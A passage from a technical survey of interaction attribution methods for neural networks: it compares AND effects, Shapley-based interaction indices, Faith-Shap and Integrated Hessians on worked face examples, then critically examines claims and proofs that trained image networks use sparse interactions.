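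| Measurement | Model | Variables | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, every masked state | VGG-16 and ResNets | 10 blocks | 1,024 |
| *KernelSHAP-IQ*, every masked state | Vision transformer | 16 patches | 65,536 |
| Kang and colleagues, SPEX | LLaVA-NeXT | 48 blocks | 27,648 at the standard setting |
| Butler and colleagues, ProxySPEX | CLIP | 60–85 patches and words | up to about 4,400 |

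ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in both text and image-captioning tasks, which they call a hierarchy. When a set had one of the largest coefficients, so did more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one of its members. A network can have this pattern without having many low-order AND effects. For example, a pure conjunction has it because its Walsh terms are all equal, as with the eight terms of the conjunctive classifier.

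The coefficients can be converted into AND effects with a formula that Kang and colleagues give, where F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of set T:

I(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ_{T ⊇ S} F(T)

The search starts with Fourier coefficients because each one is an average over all the masked states, so independent errors mostly cancel out. With ten variables, an error of σ in each output becomes σ/32 in a coefficient. But converting the coefficients to AND effects multiplies by 2^|S|, where |S| is the number of variables in the set S, so an error of 0.01 in a coefficient of order 5 becomes 0.32 in the AND effect of the same set. Setting small coefficients to zero removes much of the noise, but the conversion still magnifies any error in the remaining ones.

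Random masks also seldom reveal high-order conjunctions. All ten members of an order-10 set are visible in only one in 1,024 random masks, so a sample of 3,000 would include about three such masks. A method can therefore predict the outputs on new random masks very well and still miss a conjunction that matters on the complete photograph. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if there is no underlying sparsity.

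## Other measures of interaction

In the face example, the eyes and nose have a joint effect of 0.2 when the mouth is hidden and 1.5 when it is visible. The AND effect of the eyes and nose is 0.2, and the difference of 1.3 is the AND effect of all three parts. Most other measures weight the two joint effects differently. In the formulas here, Δ_S(T) is the joint effect of the parts in S when the parts in T, called the context, are also visible. The AND effect I(S) is therefore Δ_S(∅).

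### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index for groups of players in 1999. To compute it for two parts, one reveals all the parts in random order, with those two always appearing together, and records their joint effect given the parts already revealed. The index is the average over all orders. The mouth appears before the eyes and nose in half of the orders, so the index for the eyes and nose is (0.2 + 1.5)/2 = 0.85. The index is 0.75 for the eyes and mouth and 0.65 for the nose and mouth.

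The same index can be written as a sum of AND effects:

SII(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

Each pair's score is therefore its own AND effect plus half of the triple's AND effect of 1.3. For a single part, the formula gives the Shapley value.

The index gives the nose and mouth 0.65 even though their AND effect is zero. This is reasonable for a measure of whether two parts tend to reinforce each other across different combinations of other visible parts, because the nose and mouth do so whenever the eyes are visible. The index measures this tendency well, but the sum of its values is not useful. For a face that scored 2.0, the three pairs total 2.25 and all seven sets total 5.55.

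*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that this inflation grows with the size of the conjunction. If n parts are worth 1 point together and nothing otherwise, the pairs' indices add up to n/2, which is 5 points for ten parts. Subtracting half of each pair's index from the Shapley value of each of its two members restores the right total. In the worked face example, this leaves −0.02 for the eyes and −0.12 each for the nose and mouth, although each part raises the score when shown alone.

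Averaging can also hide an interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a majority vote as one example. For a face, this would be a classifier that returns 1 when at least two of the three parts are visible. Any two parts have a joint effect of 1 when the third is hidden and −1 when it is visible, so the index for every pair is zero, even though no single part makes the classifier return 1. The index for the triple is −2.

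### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted an index that divides the score without counting anything twice. Their user first chooses a maximum set size k. Sets smaller than k keep their AND effects, and each effect of a larger set is divided equally among its subsets of size k:

STI(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} I(T) / (|T| choose k), for |S| = k

With k = 2, dividing the triple's 1.3 equally among its three pairs adds 0.43 to each, bringing the eyes and nose to 0.63, the eyes and mouth to 0.53, and the nose and mouth to 0.43. The single parts keep 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the total is 2.0. Setting k = 1 gives the Shapley values, and setting k to the number of parts gives the AND effects.

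This index can also be computed by revealing parts in random order, but without keeping the pair together. For each order, the pair's joint effect is measured in the context of the parts that appeared before both members. The mouth comes before both in a third of the orders and the context is blank in the rest, so the average is ⅔ × 0.2 + ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.63.

The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. The method measures the low-order terms at the fully masked picture and assigns the remainder to the sets of size k.

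The Shapley–Taylor index is useful for reporting, in few enough numbers to read, how much of a score comes from single parts and how much from combinations. In the worked face example, single parts contribute 0.4 and combinations contribute 1.6. For the majority vote, each pair gets ⅓ and each part gets zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues consider much more intuitive than the Shapley interaction index's result. However, you can no longer tell from a pair's number whether the pair is sufficient. For example, the 0.43 for the nose and mouth comes entirely from a combination that also needs the eyes.

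The choice of baseline affects these indices, as it does AND effects. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that the properties of the Shapley–Taylor index depend on how features are removed. A feature that the model doesn't use is guaranteed to get zero if the fillings ignore the visible features, but not if the fillings are conditioned on them. In the earlier example of the eyes-only classifier and the generative model that painted in faces, the order-2 index would give the nose 6 points, as many as the eyes.

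### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. Besides being a fair division, it is the best additive approximation to the scores of all the masked states, for a certain choice of weights. Faith-Shap extends this from single parts to sets of up to ℓ parts. It chooses one number E(T) for each such set so as to minimise

Σ_S μ(S) [ v(x_S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ ℓ} E(T) ]²

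The fit must be exact for the complete and fully masked pictures. For a picture with s of n parts visible, the weight μ is proportional to 1 / [(n choose s) · s · (n − s)]. With nine facial parts, a picture with one part visible or one part hidden counts 35 times as much as a picture with four visible. Tsai and colleagues prove that, among fits of this kind, only those with these weights satisfy the interaction versions of the usual Shapley axioms: linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency.

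For the example face with ℓ = 2, the Faith-Shap fit gives 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the pairs, and −0.02, −0.12 and −0.12 for the single parts. The pair values match the Shapley interaction index only because the face has three parts. If a pure conjunction of four parts is worth 1 point, each pair gets 0.33 from the Shapley interaction index, 0.30 from Faith-Shap and 0.17 from Shapley–Taylor.

| Set | AND effect | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 |
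|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Nose | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | −0.12 |
| Mouth | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.1 | −0.12 |
| Eyes, nose | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Eyes, mouth | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Nose, mouth | 0 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Eyes, nose, mouth | 1.3 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Total | 2.0 | 5.55 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The negative values for single parts partly correct for the large pair terms, as in the pairwise fit in the previous section. They don't mean that showing the nose alone lowers the score. The fitted scores are 0.22 too low for each single part and 0.22 too high for each pair. The Shapley–Taylor numbers reproduce the scores for single parts exactly but are 0.43 too high for each pair, so their total squared error is twice that of the fit.

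Faith-Shap is therefore the best of these indices for predicting the score of any masked picture from a short list of numbers. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with a task for 11 people. Each person contributes 1 unit, each pair loses p units through poor cooperation, and a person working alone produces nothing. If p = 0.2, the losses cancel the contributions when all 11 take part, so the whole group produces nothing. The order-2 Shapley–Taylor index is zero for every person and every pair, even though any group of two to ten people produces something. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the values of 1 and −0.2 used to define the task.

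AND effects describe this task even worse than Shapley–Taylor does. The subset formula gives 1.8 for each pair, −3 for each triple, 4 for each group of four, and so on, to −11 for the whole group, a total of 2,036 nonzero effects. They all come from the single small irregularity that a person working alone produces 0 instead of 1. AND effects have to reproduce this exactly, so the effect of each larger set has to correct for the effects of the smaller sets inside it.

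A good fit can still miss the interaction. For the majority vote, Faith-Shap with ℓ = 2 gives ⅓ to each part and zero to each pair, so the classifier looks additive. Dhamdhere and colleagues' criticism of the Shapley interaction index applies here too.

Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all masked states equally. The pairwise fit to the conjunctive classifier in the previous section is that classifier's Faith-Banzhaf index. FIxLIP and the BiomedCLIP study use weighted Banzhaf interactions, which are closely related.

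### The multi-order interaction of a pair

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, keep contexts of different sizes apart. Their multi-order interaction is the average joint effect of parts i and j over all contexts with exactly m other visible parts:

I^(m)(i, j) = average of Δ_{ij}(T) over all T with |T| = m

In the face example, the context size m can only be 0 or 1. The three pairs have effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 at m = 0, and 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3 at m = 1. For any number of parts, averaging a pair's effects over all context sizes gives its Shapley interaction index. For the majority vote, the measure gives 1 at m = 0 and −1 at m = 1, so it shows the interaction that the average cancels out.

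The papers call m the "order" of the interaction, but it is the size of the context and says little about the size of the pattern. Suppose a classifier divides a portrait into the nine CelebA parts and gives 6 points when the left eye, nose and mouth are all visible. It has one AND-interaction, of order 3. The eye and nose have a joint effect of 6 in any context that includes the mouth and zero in any other. A random context of m parts, drawn from the seven that remain, includes the mouth with probability m/7, so

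I^(m)(eye, nose) = 6m/7

The multi-order interaction between the eye and the nose rises steadily from 0 at m = 0 to 6 at m = 7. A paper that used this measure would therefore report a strong high-order interaction between them, although the pattern has only three members.

In a 2020 note, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that I^(m) mixes patterns of different sizes and offer a purified version, J^(m). J^(m) is the average AND effect of the sets made up of the pair and exactly m other parts. For the eye and nose, J^(1) is 6/7, because one of the seven possible third parts completes the pattern, and every other J^(m) is zero. But computing J^(m) requires the alternating sums of the subset formula, so small errors in the outputs grow as they do in that formula.

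I^(m) avoids this problem. Each joint effect combines only four outputs, so its error variance is 4σ² whatever the context size m. Averaging over a sample of contexts reduces the error, which makes the measure practical for fine divisions of an image. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, apply it to photographs split into 16 × 16 patches, with the log odds of the correct class as the output and the average pixel value as the baseline. They sample the contexts, pairs and photographs and compare the average strength |I^(m)| across values of m.

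One argument for the multi-order interaction is that it also divides up the network's output. The complete score equals the fully masked score, plus the effect of each part alone, plus a weighted sum of the multi-order interactions of all pairs. The weight is (n − 1 − m) / [n(n − 1)], where n is the number of parts and m is the number of visible parts outside the pair, so it falls as more of the picture is visible. With nine parts, a pair's joint effect on a fully masked picture counts eight times as much as its effect when everything else is visible. These weights give each pair exactly its order-2 Shapley–Taylor index, so this is the Shapley–Taylor decomposition with each pair's share broken down by context size.

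The multi-order interaction is the right choice for finding out how much of a picture must be visible before two parts work together. For example, Zhang and colleagues expect a pair of eyes to interact only when other parts of the face are present. The measure is poorly suited to identifying those other parts because it averages over all contexts of the same size.

### Derivatives instead of masks

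Integrated Hessians, proposed by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, uses no partly masked pictures. It builds on integrated gradients, which scores a pixel by adding up the network's sensitivity to it while the whole picture fades in from a baseline. The score of pixel i is itself a function of the picture, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients to it a second time and find how much of that score is due to pixel j. For two different pixels the result is

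Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫∫ αβ · f_ij(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

Here b is the baseline picture, f_ij is the second derivative of the output with respect to the two pixels, and α and β run from 0 to 1. The second derivative measures how changing one pixel alters the network's sensitivity to the other. The method computes these derivatives at a series of blends between the baseline and the complete picture. With a black baseline, the blends are darker copies of the photograph, so they have no holes or artificial edges.

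The eight scores of the worked face are not enough to compute Γ, because the method also needs the network's output when parts are only partly faded in. One way to get these outputs is to let the switches in the expression 0.2e + 0.1n + 0.1m + 0.2en + 0.1em + 1.3enm take any value from 0 to 1. Each term with k parts then splits into k² equal shares, one for each ordered pair of parts, including each part paired with itself. The term 1.3enm, for example, splits into nine shares of 0.144. Adding Γ_ij and Γ_ji gives 0.39 for eyes and nose, 0.34 for eyes and mouth, and 0.29 for nose and mouth. The self-interactions are 0.42 for eyes, 0.29 for nose and 0.27 for mouth, and all six values add up to 2.0.

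Janizek and colleagues interpret a feature's self-interaction as its main effect after subtracting its interactions with other features. But in the conjunctive classifier, 6enm, each part has a self-interaction of 0.67, and the three together make up a third of the score, even though no part adds anything on its own.

The result also depends on how the network responds when features are only partly masked. A classifier with the output 6e²nm has the same eight scores as the conjunctive classifier, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. But its eyes–nose interaction is 1.5 instead of 1.33, and its nose–mouth interaction is 0.75 instead of 1.33. Every measure based on masks gives these two classifiers identical results. The difference is useful if one cares how the network responds to partly faded faces.

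Γ is harder to apply to the many image networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, max(0, e + n − 1) is a perfect AND of two switches, with an AND effect of 1. Its second derivatives are zero except along the crease where the output starts to rise, so calculating Γ directly would show no interaction. Janizek and colleagues include a separate procedure for ReLU networks.

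Integrated Hessians still needs a baseline as the starting point of its path. As with masking, a pixel that equals its baseline value has no interactions, because x_i − b_i is zero. Where no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues suggest Expected Hessians, which averages the result over many baselines drawn from the training data.

The main argument for Integrated Hessians is that it needs less computation when there are many features. The number of model runs needed for exact Shapley indices grows exponentially with the number of features, while Integrated Hessians takes derivatives at a fixed number of points along the path. Janizek and colleagues report that it is faster than existing methods when the number of features is large. It is suited to finding which pairs of many small features influence each other, provided that interactions among larger groups can be ignored. In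 one of their text examples, two models were given the sentence "this movie was not bad". The model that correctly classified it as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the model that classified it as negative had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "not".

### A comparison on formulas with known patterns

In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, published at the CVPR conference in 2023, Ren and colleagues tested several measures on functions whose patterns they knew. One of the functions is

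y = x_1x_3 + x_3x_4x_5 + x_4x_6, with every variable equal to 0 or 1

One example has three true patterns: {1, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 6}. For each measure, Ren and colleagues compared the true patterns with an equal number of top-ranked sets, dividing the number of sets in both lists by the number in at least one. They also trained two small networks to reproduce AND-OR formulas and treated the patterns in the formulas as the networks' true patterns.

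| Test | AND effects | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley–Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition–multiplication formulas | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Formulas from the group's paper on baselines | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Five-layer network | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Five-layer network with skip connections | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The perfect scores on the addition–multiplication formulas follow from the interaction distribution axiom, because the ground truth consists of products of on-off variables, which are the terms the Harsanyi dividend uses. If the ground truth had consisted of Walsh terms, the AND effects would have produced long lists of wrong sets.

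The other measures also lose points for working as designed. The order-2 Shapley–Taylor index assigns no value to sets of three variables, so it can find at most two of the three patterns in y, an overlap of 0.5. The Shapley interaction index ranks single variables by their Shapley values, which can exceed the value of any pattern. In x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_4, the variable x_1 gets 1.5 and each true pair gets 1, so x_1 takes one of the top three places.

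The results for the two trained networks are more informative, because a network may not learn the formula in the form its designer wrote. The scores of 0.97 and 0.98 show that AND effects can recover known conjunctions from a network that has learned them. Both networks were small and took lists of numbers as input rather than images.

Ren and colleagues' second test measured how closely the values for the sets inside each masked state add up to the output. AND effects have practically no error because they reconstruct the output exactly. On a five-layer network trained to detect television commercials, the mean squared error was 6,231 for the Shapley interaction index, which was never meant to be added up this way. It was 182 for Shapley–Taylor with k = 2 and 126 for plain Shapley values, which contain no interactions. The comparison did not include Integrated Hessians or Faith-Shap, the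 one index designed to keep this kind of error small.

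## How many interactions a network uses on one image

Exact reconstruction uses every AND effect, and ten input variables produce 1,023. The decomposition is therefore easy to read only if most effects are close to zero. The algebra does not guarantee this, so researchers have to check it on trained networks.

### The counts

In 2023, Li and Zhang counted the salient interactions in image networks that had learned two easy tasks, telling a handwritten 3 from other digits and spotting eyeglasses in CelebA portraits. The networks included LeNet, AlexNet and several VGG and ResNet networks, and all were at least 99.5% accurate. Li and Zhang computed the interactions' effects on 100 digits and 50 portraits, each divided into eight to ten annotated parts. They treated an interaction as salient if its effect was more than 5% of the largest effect, and found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions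 per input. For a portrait with nine parts, that is between 4% and 16% of the 511 possible sets of parts.

The range also covers networks trained on tables of numbers and on 3D shapes, and Li and Zhang give no separate figure for images. They averaged each effect over several versions of the background, from fully masked to fully visible. This probably lowers the count a little, because it evens out irregularities that occur with only one background.

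The August 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues used harder material, the four ImageNet networks and 1,000 photographs described earlier. It set the threshold for a salient interaction at 2% of the average gap between complete and fully masked scores. The average number of salient interactions per input was between 10.2 and 79.1, depending on the model. Ten variables give 2,048 candidates, counting AND and OR separately, or 2,036 after removing the two empty sets and the duplicate entry for each single block. Even the highest average is under 4% of either total. This range is also pooled, since the models include language models and PointNet, a network for 3D shapes. Zhang and colleagues report that the count stayed fairly stable across model sizes.

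*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* reports a similar figure for several networks and tasks, typically no more than about 50 interactions per input across 100 inputs.

The 2023 and August 2026 studies both come from Quanshi Zhang's group in Shanghai, so it matters whether other groups find the same thing. Butler and colleagues, who work elsewhere, have a related result, in which ProxySPEX needed roughly 200 Fourier coefficients for CLIP. This supports the general idea that a network's response to masking can have a short description, but it doesn't confirm the counts of AND effects. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), a study of language models, treats sparsity as a fact that faster algorithms can exploit. One of the algorithms it lists, the Sparse Möbius Transform, takes on the order of nK log n steps to find K important interactions among n variables.

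### How well a short list reproduces the scores

Hundreds of effects just below the threshold could add up to a large part of the score, even if few exceed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the 100 strongest interactions for each input, added a constant to correct the average, and compared the result with the network's output on every masked state. R² was 0.997 ± 0.002 across models, so the typical error was between 5% and 6% of the standard deviation of the outputs.

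The strongest evidence for sparsity is that 100 effects and a constant can approximate all 1,024 outputs for a photograph with ten blocks. Exact reconstruction only re-expresses those outputs as 1,024 other numbers. Independent random outputs would compress much less well, with the best 100 Walsh terms explaining only about 43% of their variation.

This result concerns the top 100 interactions, though, which is more than the average number of salient interactions in any of the models. An R² near 1 is also not evidence that the list contains conjunctions, because a network that scored each block separately would reach an R² of exactly 1 with ten single-block effects.

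R² also gives the complete photograph the same weight as each of the 1,023 masked states. A list that was exact on every masked state could be wrong by 1.75 standard deviations on the complete photograph and still reach an R² of 0.997. For an additive network with ten equal blocks, that error would be 28% of the gap between the complete and fully masked scores. Reporting the error on the complete photograph separately would show whether the list has this problem.

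### What the count depends on

Both studies choose AND and OR effects using a penalty on the sum of their absolute values, so some sparsity comes from the method. The 2,046 effects have to match 1,023 masked outputs (leaving out the fully masked one). A linear programme of this kind always has a best solution with no more non-zero unknowns than equations, so the penalty can set half the effects to zero even for random outputs. But only half are guaranteed to be zero, and on the reported averages more than 96% fall below the threshold.

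In *Where We Have Arrived*, Ren and colleagues counted AND effects alone, without the AND–OR split, but only for language models and one small network trained on a table of numbers. They first removed noise of up to 4% of the gap from each output. The averages for three language models were 28.7, 50.5 and 30.1 salient interactions out of 1,024.

The threshold is more of a problem. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that most effects below it are exactly zero. Computing an effect means adding and subtracting exponentially many outputs, so they consider it unrealistic for the total to be tiny without being zero. Yet they also describe the effects below the threshold, sorted by size, as shrinking roughly exponentially. If most were exactly zero, the sorted effects would drop to zero at some point instead of fading out.

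How the interaction effects shrink from largest to smallest matters as much as how many exceed any one threshold. For example, the sorted effects might halve every ten places in one network, while in another the second-largest is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of the largest, and so on.

| Threshold, as a share of the largest effect | Effects above it if they halve every ten places | Effects above it if they shrink as 1/rank |
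|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 10 |
| 5% | 43 | 20 |
| 1% | 66 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

With a 5% threshold, the second network looks twice as sparse as the first, even though the effects below the threshold would make up more than half of the total size of all 1,023 effects. Plotting R² against the number of interactions kept would distinguish the two networks without a threshold.

The choice of variables can produce sparsity as well. If a network ignores a block, every interaction that includes it has zero effect. A network that ignored four of the ten blocks could have at most 63 nonzero AND effects, even if its response to the other six were completely irregular. The reported averages are compatible with this possibility. It would help to know how many blocks take part in at least one salient interaction, since 50 effects spread over ten blocks would be a much more interesting finding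 than 50 effects among six.

Two checks used different variables and got similar results. Ren and colleagues enlarged the parts of the handwritten digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, and the effects stayed sparse. This changed the size of the variables but not their number. Li and Zhang replaced the annotated facial parts with superpixels, irregular patches of similar colour that an algorithm finds automatically, and again found few strong effects in two ResNets. Neither check shows how the number of strong effects grows as the image is divided more finely. Going from ten variables to 25 raises the number of possible AND effects from about a thousand to 33.5 million, so even if only a tiny fraction were strong, there would be many of them.

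### The 2024 proof

In 2023 Li and Zhang wrote that a theoretical proof of their findings might not exist. Ren and colleagues then attempted one for sparsity in *Where We Have Arrived*, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Let ū(m) be the average score over all masked states with m visible variables, minus the fully masked score. Their theorem assumes that:

1. no interaction has more than M members, where M is smaller than the number of variables n;
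2. ū(m) never falls as m increases;
3. for some positive constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p ū(m) whenever m′ ≤ m.

The third condition limits how much confidence the network loses when parts of the image are hidden. If p = 1, the network must keep at least half of the average rise in score when half the variables remain visible. If p = 2, it must keep at least a quarter.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, uses the same conditions and defends the first on the grounds that extremely high-order interactions are usually overfitted patterns. That seems reasonable for a conjunction of 100 words, but less so with only ten variables.

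The proof starts from exact reconstruction. A set of k variables lies inside a randomly chosen set of m variables with probability (m choose k)/(n choose k). Write A(k) for the sum of all the effects of order k. Then, for M ≤ m ≤ n,

ū(m) = Σ_{k=1}^{M} [(m choose k) / (n choose k)] A(k)

Conditions 2 and 3 keep the left side between 0 and m^p ū(1). The equations for different values of m then restrict the sums A(k). Ren and colleagues write these sums as a polynomial in n with leading power p + δ.

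To get from sums to a count, they have to deal with effects that cancel. Let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute effects of order k. If ten pairs have an effect of +1 and nine have −1, A(2) is 1, the absolute effects total 19, and η(2) is 1/19. The total absolute effect at order k is |A(k)|/|η(k)|, so at most |A(k)|/(τ|η(k)|) effects can reach a threshold τ. This gives the bound on R(k), the number of salient interactions of order k:

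R(k) ≤ [ū(1) / (τ|η(k)|)] × |λ(k) n^(p+δ) + lower powers of n|

Here λ(k) is between −1 and 1. If δ is small and the effects don't mostly cancel, the count grows roughly like n^p, far more slowly than the number of possible sets.

Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on 1,000 sentences, again with ten variables. Condition 2 held for 84.5% to 89.9% of sentences, depending on the language model, and the rest were only somewhat less sparse. In the published version, the average p was between 1.11 and 1.18. The upper bound averaged 184 to 293 for the language models, while the actual number averaged about 29 to 51. These checks did not include any image networks.

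The weak point is δ. The theorem limits it only through another quantity that can be arbitrarily close to zero, so δ can be large. Suppose a score depends only on how many of ten patches are visible, and takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 as the number rises from none to ten. This meets all three conditions. The score never falls, p = 1.82 is enough, and the effect of order 10 is exactly zero, so M can be 9, the value that Ren and colleagues use in their experiments. Yet the other 1,022 AND effects are all non-zero:

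| Order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each set | 1 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 8 | −15 | 25 | −35 | 35 | 0 |

The effects within each order don't cancel either. The theorem still holds for this score, but the 210 effects of order 6 add up to −3,150, so δ is about 1.7 and the bound is larger than the number of sets. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee sparsity without a separate limit on δ.

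The conditions also exclude some of the sparsest classifiers. The conjunctive classifier returns 0 when only one part is visible, so ū(1) = 0, and no value of p satisfies condition 3 when the complete face scores 6. The classifier in the worked face example satisfies condition 3 because its single parts have small effects, but it requires p = 4.2.

### When five patches out of ten are enough

A network might recognise grass once it sees enough of it, regardless of where. For example, its score might be 1 when at least five of ten patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. This rule fits in one sentence, but writing it as a sum of AND-interactions takes 638 terms, one for each set of five or more patches.

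Sets of fewer than five patches have no effect. Each set of five has an effect of 1. A set of six contains six sets of five, whose effects add up to 6, but the score is still only 1, so the set of six needs an effect of −5. A set of seven contains 21 sets of five and seven sets of six, which add up to 21 − 35 = −14, so its own effect has to be 15. The corrections keep growing:

| Order | Number of sets | Effect of each set |
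|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 1 |
| 6 | 210 | −5 |
| 7 | 120 | 15 |
| 8 | 45 | −35 |
| 9 | 10 | 70 |
| 10 | 1 | −126 |

That makes 638 non-zero effects out of 1,023, and the largest is 126 times the size of the score. Using only OR effects leaves 386 non-zero effects, the largest of which is +126.

The score never falls as more patches appear, so condition 2 holds. Condition 1 fails because the effect of order 10 isn't zero. Condition 3 fails for every p, since the average is 0 with four patches visible and 1 with five.

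Ren and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this sort, including noisy outputs, periodic functions and tasks that depend on every variable at once. To illustrate the last, they trained a small network to judge whether a ten-digit string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. It got all 1,000 training strings right, and p was between about 9.9 and 19.7. They regard such tasks as untypical of classification. Parity surely is untypical, but a rule that requires enough of a texture seems less so. A real network would probably apply such a rule more gradually, which would reduce the corrections.

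### The 2026 conditions

The preprint by Zhang and colleagues drops both the limit on order and the constant p. It considers the average output v̄(k) over all masked states with k visible variables, scaled so that the fully masked picture scores 0 and the complete one at most 1. The average must rise with k, and it must do so smoothly:

|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

The left side is the difference between consecutive steps of the curve, so a straight line satisfies the condition with C = 0. The table applies both sets of conditions to scores on ten patches, with each score scaled so that the complete picture scores 1. The staircase is the score from the section on the 2024 proof.

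| Score | Non-zero AND effects | Smallest p that works | Smallest C that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patch adds the same amount | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if three particular patches are visible | 1 | none | 0.67 |
| 1 if all ten patches are visible | 1 | none | 10 |
| Staircase | 1,022 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 1 if at least five patches are visible | 638 | none | 10 |

The smoothness condition is an improvement because it accepts the conjunction of three patches and, when C is below 1.67, rules out the staircase. But it rejects both the single conjunction of ten patches, which has one effect, and the five-patch rule, which has 638. A network that fails the condition may therefore still be sparse.

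The bound on the number of salient interactions is

U = M / (ηε)

where ε is both the allowed error in each output and the threshold for a salient effect. M now has a different meaning from the 2024 paper. Add up the AND effects of each order, do the same for the OR effects, and take the sum of the absolute values of these totals. M is the smallest value this sum can have if the effects are to reproduce the average outputs to within ε. The cancellation term η is the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of all the individual absolute effects. If the totals add up to M, the individual effects add up to M/η, and at most M/(ηε) of them can exceed ε.

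Both conditions concern averages, so everything they restrict goes into M. Effects that cancel leave those averages unchanged. For example, in the network where each patch adds the same amount, 22 of the 45 pairs could be given an extra effect of +1 and another 22 an effect of −1. The average outputs would stay the same, so the network would still satisfy both conditions with the same M, but it would have 44 more interactions. The difference would appear only in η, and computing η requires the individual effects, so the bound can't replace the measurement.

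For image networks, η averaged 0.247 and was above 0.1 on at least 86.9% of the samples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that η is not extremely small, but this average means that the order totals are typically only about a quarter as large as the individual effects behind them. Language models had less cancellation, with an average η of 0.376.

The effects must account for the whole rise in score from 0 to 1, so M is at least about 1 for a photograph with an average gap. With ε = 0.02 and η = 0.247, the bound is at least 1/(0.247 × 0.02), or about 200 interactions. With η = 0.1, it is at least about 500. Both are well below 2,048 but well above the averages Zhang and colleagues measured.

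They tested the two conditions on image networks using the 13 merged blocks described earlier. They say the conditions hold for most inputs across their models but give no percentage for image networks, so it is unclear what share of photographs the theory covers.

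## Testing whether the interactions belong to the network or to the arithmetic

A short list of interactions may reproduce a network's scores on masked pictures even if the network doesn't use those interactions. The formula turns any table of scores into effects that add up to those scores. The effect assigned to the set {eyes, nose, mouth} might therefore be only a term in a sum that doesn't correspond to any pattern in the network.

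Li and Zhang raised this objection to their own group's work in 2023. They wrote that I(S) could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the network's output, and that earlier studies had not sufficiently supported the claim that networks learn "symbolic concepts", the group's name for salient interactions. They argued that if the interactions are meaningful, the same ones should appear in different images of a category and in different networks trained for the same task, and each should push the score in a consistent direction. If I(S) were only a transformation, they expected an interaction found in one image to be missing from the next.

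### The same interactions on different images

Li and Zhang used hand-marked parts, which match from one image to the next. For each category they counted how often each set of parts was salient and collected the most frequent sets in a dictionary. They then measured how much of each image's list the dictionary covers:

ρ(k) = average over images of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|

Here D_k is the dictionary of the k most frequent sets, and Ω_x is the list of salient interactions on image x. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones. In this test, an interaction counted as salient if its effect exceeded 10% of the largest effect. With Li and Zhang's usual threshold of 5%, the same coverage took 40 to 150 interactions. Both ranges include results for tables of numbers and 3D shapes as well as images.

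In their 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-50 that recognises eyeglasses. On 50 portraits with nine annotated parts, the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones. For 3D models of motorbikes, they covered 68.7%. Nine parts give about 1,000 candidate interactions if AND and OR count separately, so 100 candidates chosen at random would cover only about 10% of the salient ones.

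But 10% is too low a baseline, because Zhang and colleagues chose the dictionary using the same 50 portraits they tested it on. Some interactions would recur by chance even if each portrait's list were random. With 40 random interactions per portrait, the 100 most frequent would cover about 23%. Building the dictionary from half of the portraits and testing it on the other half would remove the advantage of choosing and testing on the same portraits.

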